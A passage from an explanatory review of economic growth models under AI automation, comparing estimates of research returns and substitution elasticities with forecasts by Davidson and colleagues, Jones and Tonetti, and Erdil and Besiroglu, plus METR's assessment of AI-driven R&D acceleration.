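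AI research already depends heavily on inputs that money can buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input's share of cost reflects its contribution, q in AI research is about two thirds, far above the 0.1 assumed earlier for the whole economy.

### Research done in parallel

All these estimates of r come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually, but automation could multiply that number within months. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the standard equation breaks down in that case, because it implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to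 wait for the results of others.

Trammell adds a limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, growth speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating.

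An r below 1 for AI software still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Automated researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and results instantly. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many of them. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises, so historical values of r are most reliable for modest increases in research effort.

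### Elasticity of substitution

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one replaces the other, vary. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled earlier studies of the US economy and found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5 using a model of capital, labor and purchased materials, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert and colleagues (2022) also reviewed past studies, but argue for a mean of 0.3.

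Models of automation need the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose wages rise by 10% while machines cost the same. If the division of tasks is fixed, a firm can shift its spending only a little. Over time, it can also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital-labor estimates as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, which they set to 0.3.

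However, an upper bound doesn't establish that the value is 0.3. The value for tasks should be below 0.3 if Gechert and colleagues are right, but it could be 0.5 if Oberfield and Raval are.

Jones and Tonetti also use the income earned by computers as evidence. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When σ is below 1, a rapidly improving input loses income share. The decline is good evidence that computing doesn't easily replace everything else, but it doesn't show how far below 1 σ is, especially because computers also took over new tasks during those years.

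The choice of σ matters a great deal. Suppose AI made the tasks behind a third of the economy's costs free and unlimited, and everything else stayed the same. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise about 19% at σ = 0.3, 39% at 0.45, the bottom of Knoblach and colleagues' range, and 15-fold at 0.87.

Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists about growth comes from whether capital-labor estimates of σ can be applied to tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu applied Knoblach and colleagues' range directly to tasks. They concluded that only values of σ below about one third would prevent a massive rise in output, and considered such values implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti's main value, 0.3, is just below that threshold. They are right that capital-labor estimates, including the range Erdil and Besiroglu used, are too high for tasks, but the evidence supports 0.3 only as a reasonable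 guess.

Estimates of the capital-labor elasticity would no longer apply under full automation, because an AI system that can do everything a worker does is a perfect substitute for that worker, whatever the elasticity was before. The elasticity between tasks is more likely to stay the same, because a hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing no matter who provides them. But past data rarely include cases where one task became thousands of times cheaper than another, and customers might respond to such a change by redesigning what they buy.

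In AI research, it is uncertain how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could readily make up for scarce computing power, but in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they could not. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the assumption about experiments could be right or wrong, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

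## What models fitted to data predict

Three research groups have put measured values into growth models, and their forecasts range from infinite output within six years to growth of about 2.5% a year in 2075. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to pass 30%. Davidson and colleagues asked how much automation would make growth accelerate. Jones and Tonetti simulated how quickly automation would arrive if it followed past trends.

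### What an AI worker may cost

With full automation and no technological progress, growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. The exponent is 1 divided by 0.7, labor's weight in production. If AI workers cost ten times as much, growth falls by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, and the economy has to save five times as much to make up for it.

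At a saving rate of 20%, the formula gives a maximum cost of $15,000, so their 2023 estimate was right at the threshold. With the tenfold higher estimate of the brain's operations, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow by 30%.

The 2023 price of $15,000 is out of date. If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, the same hardware would cost about $6,000 at the end of 2026.

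| Cost of one AI worker | Growth with 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (2023 estimate at 2026 prices) | 57% | 11% |
| $15,000 (2023 estimate) | 30% | 20% |
| $60,000 (tenfold brain estimate at 2026 prices) | 11% | 53% |
| $150,000 (tenfold brain estimate in 2023) | 6% | 100% |

Three years of cheaper chips therefore gave the central case more margin, but not enough to offset a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, growth in the top row would drop from 57% to 27%. The brain estimate is only a stand-in for the cost of AI labor. For jobs that AI systems already do, economists could instead use the actual cost of running those systems.

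### Feedback between software, chips and output

Growth may start to accelerate long before AI can do everything. Davidson and colleagues divide research into software, hardware and everything else. If f is the share of labor's tasks that AI performs in each sector, growth accelerates when

f(software) + 5 · f(hardware) + 0.53 · f(general research) + f(production) > 1

Each weight is the further percentage increase in AI labor that a 1% increase eventually produces through a fully automated sector. In software research, r is about 1, so 1% more research effort makes AI software 1% more efficient, and the same chips can run 1% more AI workers. In hardware research, r is about 5, so 1% more research effort eventually yields 5% more computing power for the same money.

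The other two sectors contribute by increasing the budget for chips. Labor has a weight of about 0.6 in production, so 1% more AI labor initially raises output by 0.6%. Reinvestment raises the gain to 1%, so the economy can buy 1% more chips. General research, with r = 0.32, raises output by 0.32% at first and by 0.53% after reinvestment.

Suppose AI does the same share of the work in all four sectors. The weights add up to 7.53, so a share of 13% is enough for growth to accelerate. Without the hardware term the share has to reach 39%, and without hardware and software it has to reach 65%. The low threshold therefore comes mostly from hardware. The hardware weight of 5 assumes that research will keep improving chips as effectively as it did during half a century of Moore's Law. If that weight were 2.5, the threshold would be 20%.

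In the main simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in each of the other sectors. The weighted sum is 1.33, and output reaches infinity within six years. If AI instead takes over the same share of work in every sector, output reaches infinity in 16 years with a share of 15% and in nine years with a share of 20%. The 20% case takes longer than the main simulation even though its weighted sum is higher, at 1.51, probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy.

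These dates depend on the starting growth rates, which the simulation takes from recent trends in AI, on the chosen investment rates, and on r in software. If r is 0.4, the lowest value in the survey by Cunningham and colleagues, the sum in the main simulation falls to 0.73 and growth does not accelerate. For growth to accelerate, AI would then have to do about 9% of the work in the other sectors instead of 5%.

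The most important assumption is that σ equals 1, which means unlimited AI labor in a few tasks can raise total output without limit. With 5% of production and general research automated, 1% more AI labor eventually raises output by less than 0.08%. A tenfold rise in output would take more than ten trillion times as much AI labor, and physical limits would probably stop the process well before that. The six-year result is therefore better evidence of how fast AI labor could grow than of how fast the whole economy could grow.

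### When the last tasks set the pace

Jones and Tonetti model automation as gradual. A fixed share of output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more research. They assume people get only 0.5% better at each task every year.

Their March 2026 paper has two scenarios. In the slow one, machines improve relative to people as quickly as they have in US private business since 1950. In the fast one, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

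| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in this century | Around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

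In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The fast version begins with growth at about twice the US average, so it describes an economy already automating faster than the real one was.

Past data can't show whether machines will ever do the last few percent of tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth speeds up for a while but eventually settles near 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In their baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and capital's share stays at about 36%.

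If automation follows past patterns, these three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics would not show in time whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

Long-run growth in the baseline is faster than its early decades suggest. In the slow version, the feedback loop returns about 95% of each gain, and growth eventually settles at 19% a year with population growth of 1%. If the loop returned 90%, growth would settle at 9%, and if it returned more than 100%, growth would explode. Small errors in the inputs could therefore completely change the long-run forecast while barely changing the forecast for 2075. In the fast version, the loop returns 206%, but income takes about 40 years to become infinite because the tasks still done by humans slow each round.

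*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, presents a later revision in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% instead of 9.6%, while the slow version hardly changes. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the revised σ as 0.2.

### Why the forecasts differ

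The two 2026 papers use almost the same returns to research for the whole economy (0.32 and 1/3), but their other assumptions differ widely.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, March version |
|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide r | 0.32 | 1/3 |
| σ between tasks | 1 in the main simulation | 0.3 |
| Automation | A sudden jump | Gradual, as machines become cheaper than workers |
| Hardware and software research | Separate, with r of about 5 and 1 | Part of a single stock of ideas |

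Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the single stock of ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model, where an advance in AI counts the same as any other advance. The model therefore has no loop in which AI improves AI directly, and better AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, removing the separate hardware and software loops raises the threshold from 13% to 65%, so this modeling choice alone could decide whether growth accelerates in the next few decades.

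The papers also differ on what better software does. Jones and Tonetti treat software as a product that makes up 2% of GDP, and they calculate that an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Davidson and colleagues treat AI software as a way to produce workers, so more efficient software adds labor to every task AI can do. Unlimited accounting programs would change little, but Jones and Tonetti's calculation doesn't cover unlimited AI accountants, lawyers and chip designers.

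Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whatever holds back output, whereas innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines for all tasks. This objection is plausible, since a scarce task earns a high price, which attracts inventors. But some tasks may stay scarce because they are hard to automate, however much companies spend on them. Coey concedes that extensions to the model are much easier to propose than to build.

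Most estimates of σ are well below 1, which favors Jones and Tonetti on this point. A low σ undermines the 13% threshold, which assumes that the automated tasks keep their weight in the economy. At σ = 0.5, if AI labor became 100 times as plentiful and nothing else changed, the weight of those tasks would fall from 13% to about 0.15%. A single jump in automation could still raise output, but the feedback would fade.

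Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The task model that Tadepalli built for AI research shows how fast that is. Suppose a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by k%. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the ceiling that human labor puts on output by k/(1 − σ)%. For growth to keep accelerating, the ceiling has to rise by more than 1%, so

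k > 1 − σ

AI labor must also become plentiful fast enough to bring output up to that ceiling. Growth is limited by whichever is slower, the automation of new tasks or the increase in AI labor. If AI labor multiplies but takes over no new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit output, and if AI can do more tasks but its total supply is fixed, the same labor is spread across more of them.

Jones and Tonetti's numbers for the US economy fall a little short of this condition. Research spending rises 3% a year with output, while people's share of tasks shrinks 1.7% a year, so k is about 0.57. At σ = 0.3, the condition requires k to be above 0.7. People's own improvement closes most of the gap. With that included, automating about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year would meet the condition, compared with 1.7% in the past.

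The disagreement about the long run is therefore much smaller than the forecasts suggest. Even with strong bottlenecks, growth would eventually explode if automation were slightly faster than in the past, but at a pace just above the threshold this would take many decades. An explosion this century requires much faster automation.

Growth also can't keep accelerating unless automation continues. If 3% of tasks always need a person, k falls to zero as the automated share approaches 97%, and growth can't keep accelerating however fast automation was earlier.

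### Evidence on the pace of automation

AI research meets the condition on the speed of automation more easily than the economy does. Tadepalli's central estimates imply that k is about 1.35, above the 0.39 needed at his σ of 0.61. Even if σ were 0.3, k would only need to be 0.7. The estimate of k depends on his assumption that very long research tasks become rarer at a regular rate.

The supply of AI labor is the more likely obstacle. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating on fixed computing power in 49% of draws, and the efficiency of AI systems is the tighter constraint in 80%. Acceleration lasts in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the power needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of either could make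 the true chance of lasting acceleration lower. More hardware would raise that chance, but he holds the amount fixed.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the estimate.

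METR's finding counts against the assumption that AI research will automate only as fast as the economy did in the past. It bears on the software term in Davidson and colleagues' condition, but it doesn't measure the share of chip design, other research or production that AI performs. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest kind to automate. A doubling at one company, while AI companies kept adding computing power, doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating with fixed hardware, or how soon output elsewhere would respond.

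Physical work is the largest gap in this evidence. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labor by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy. That follows if robots do match people at general labor, but the forecast applies a trend measured mostly on software and research tasks to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed they could work.
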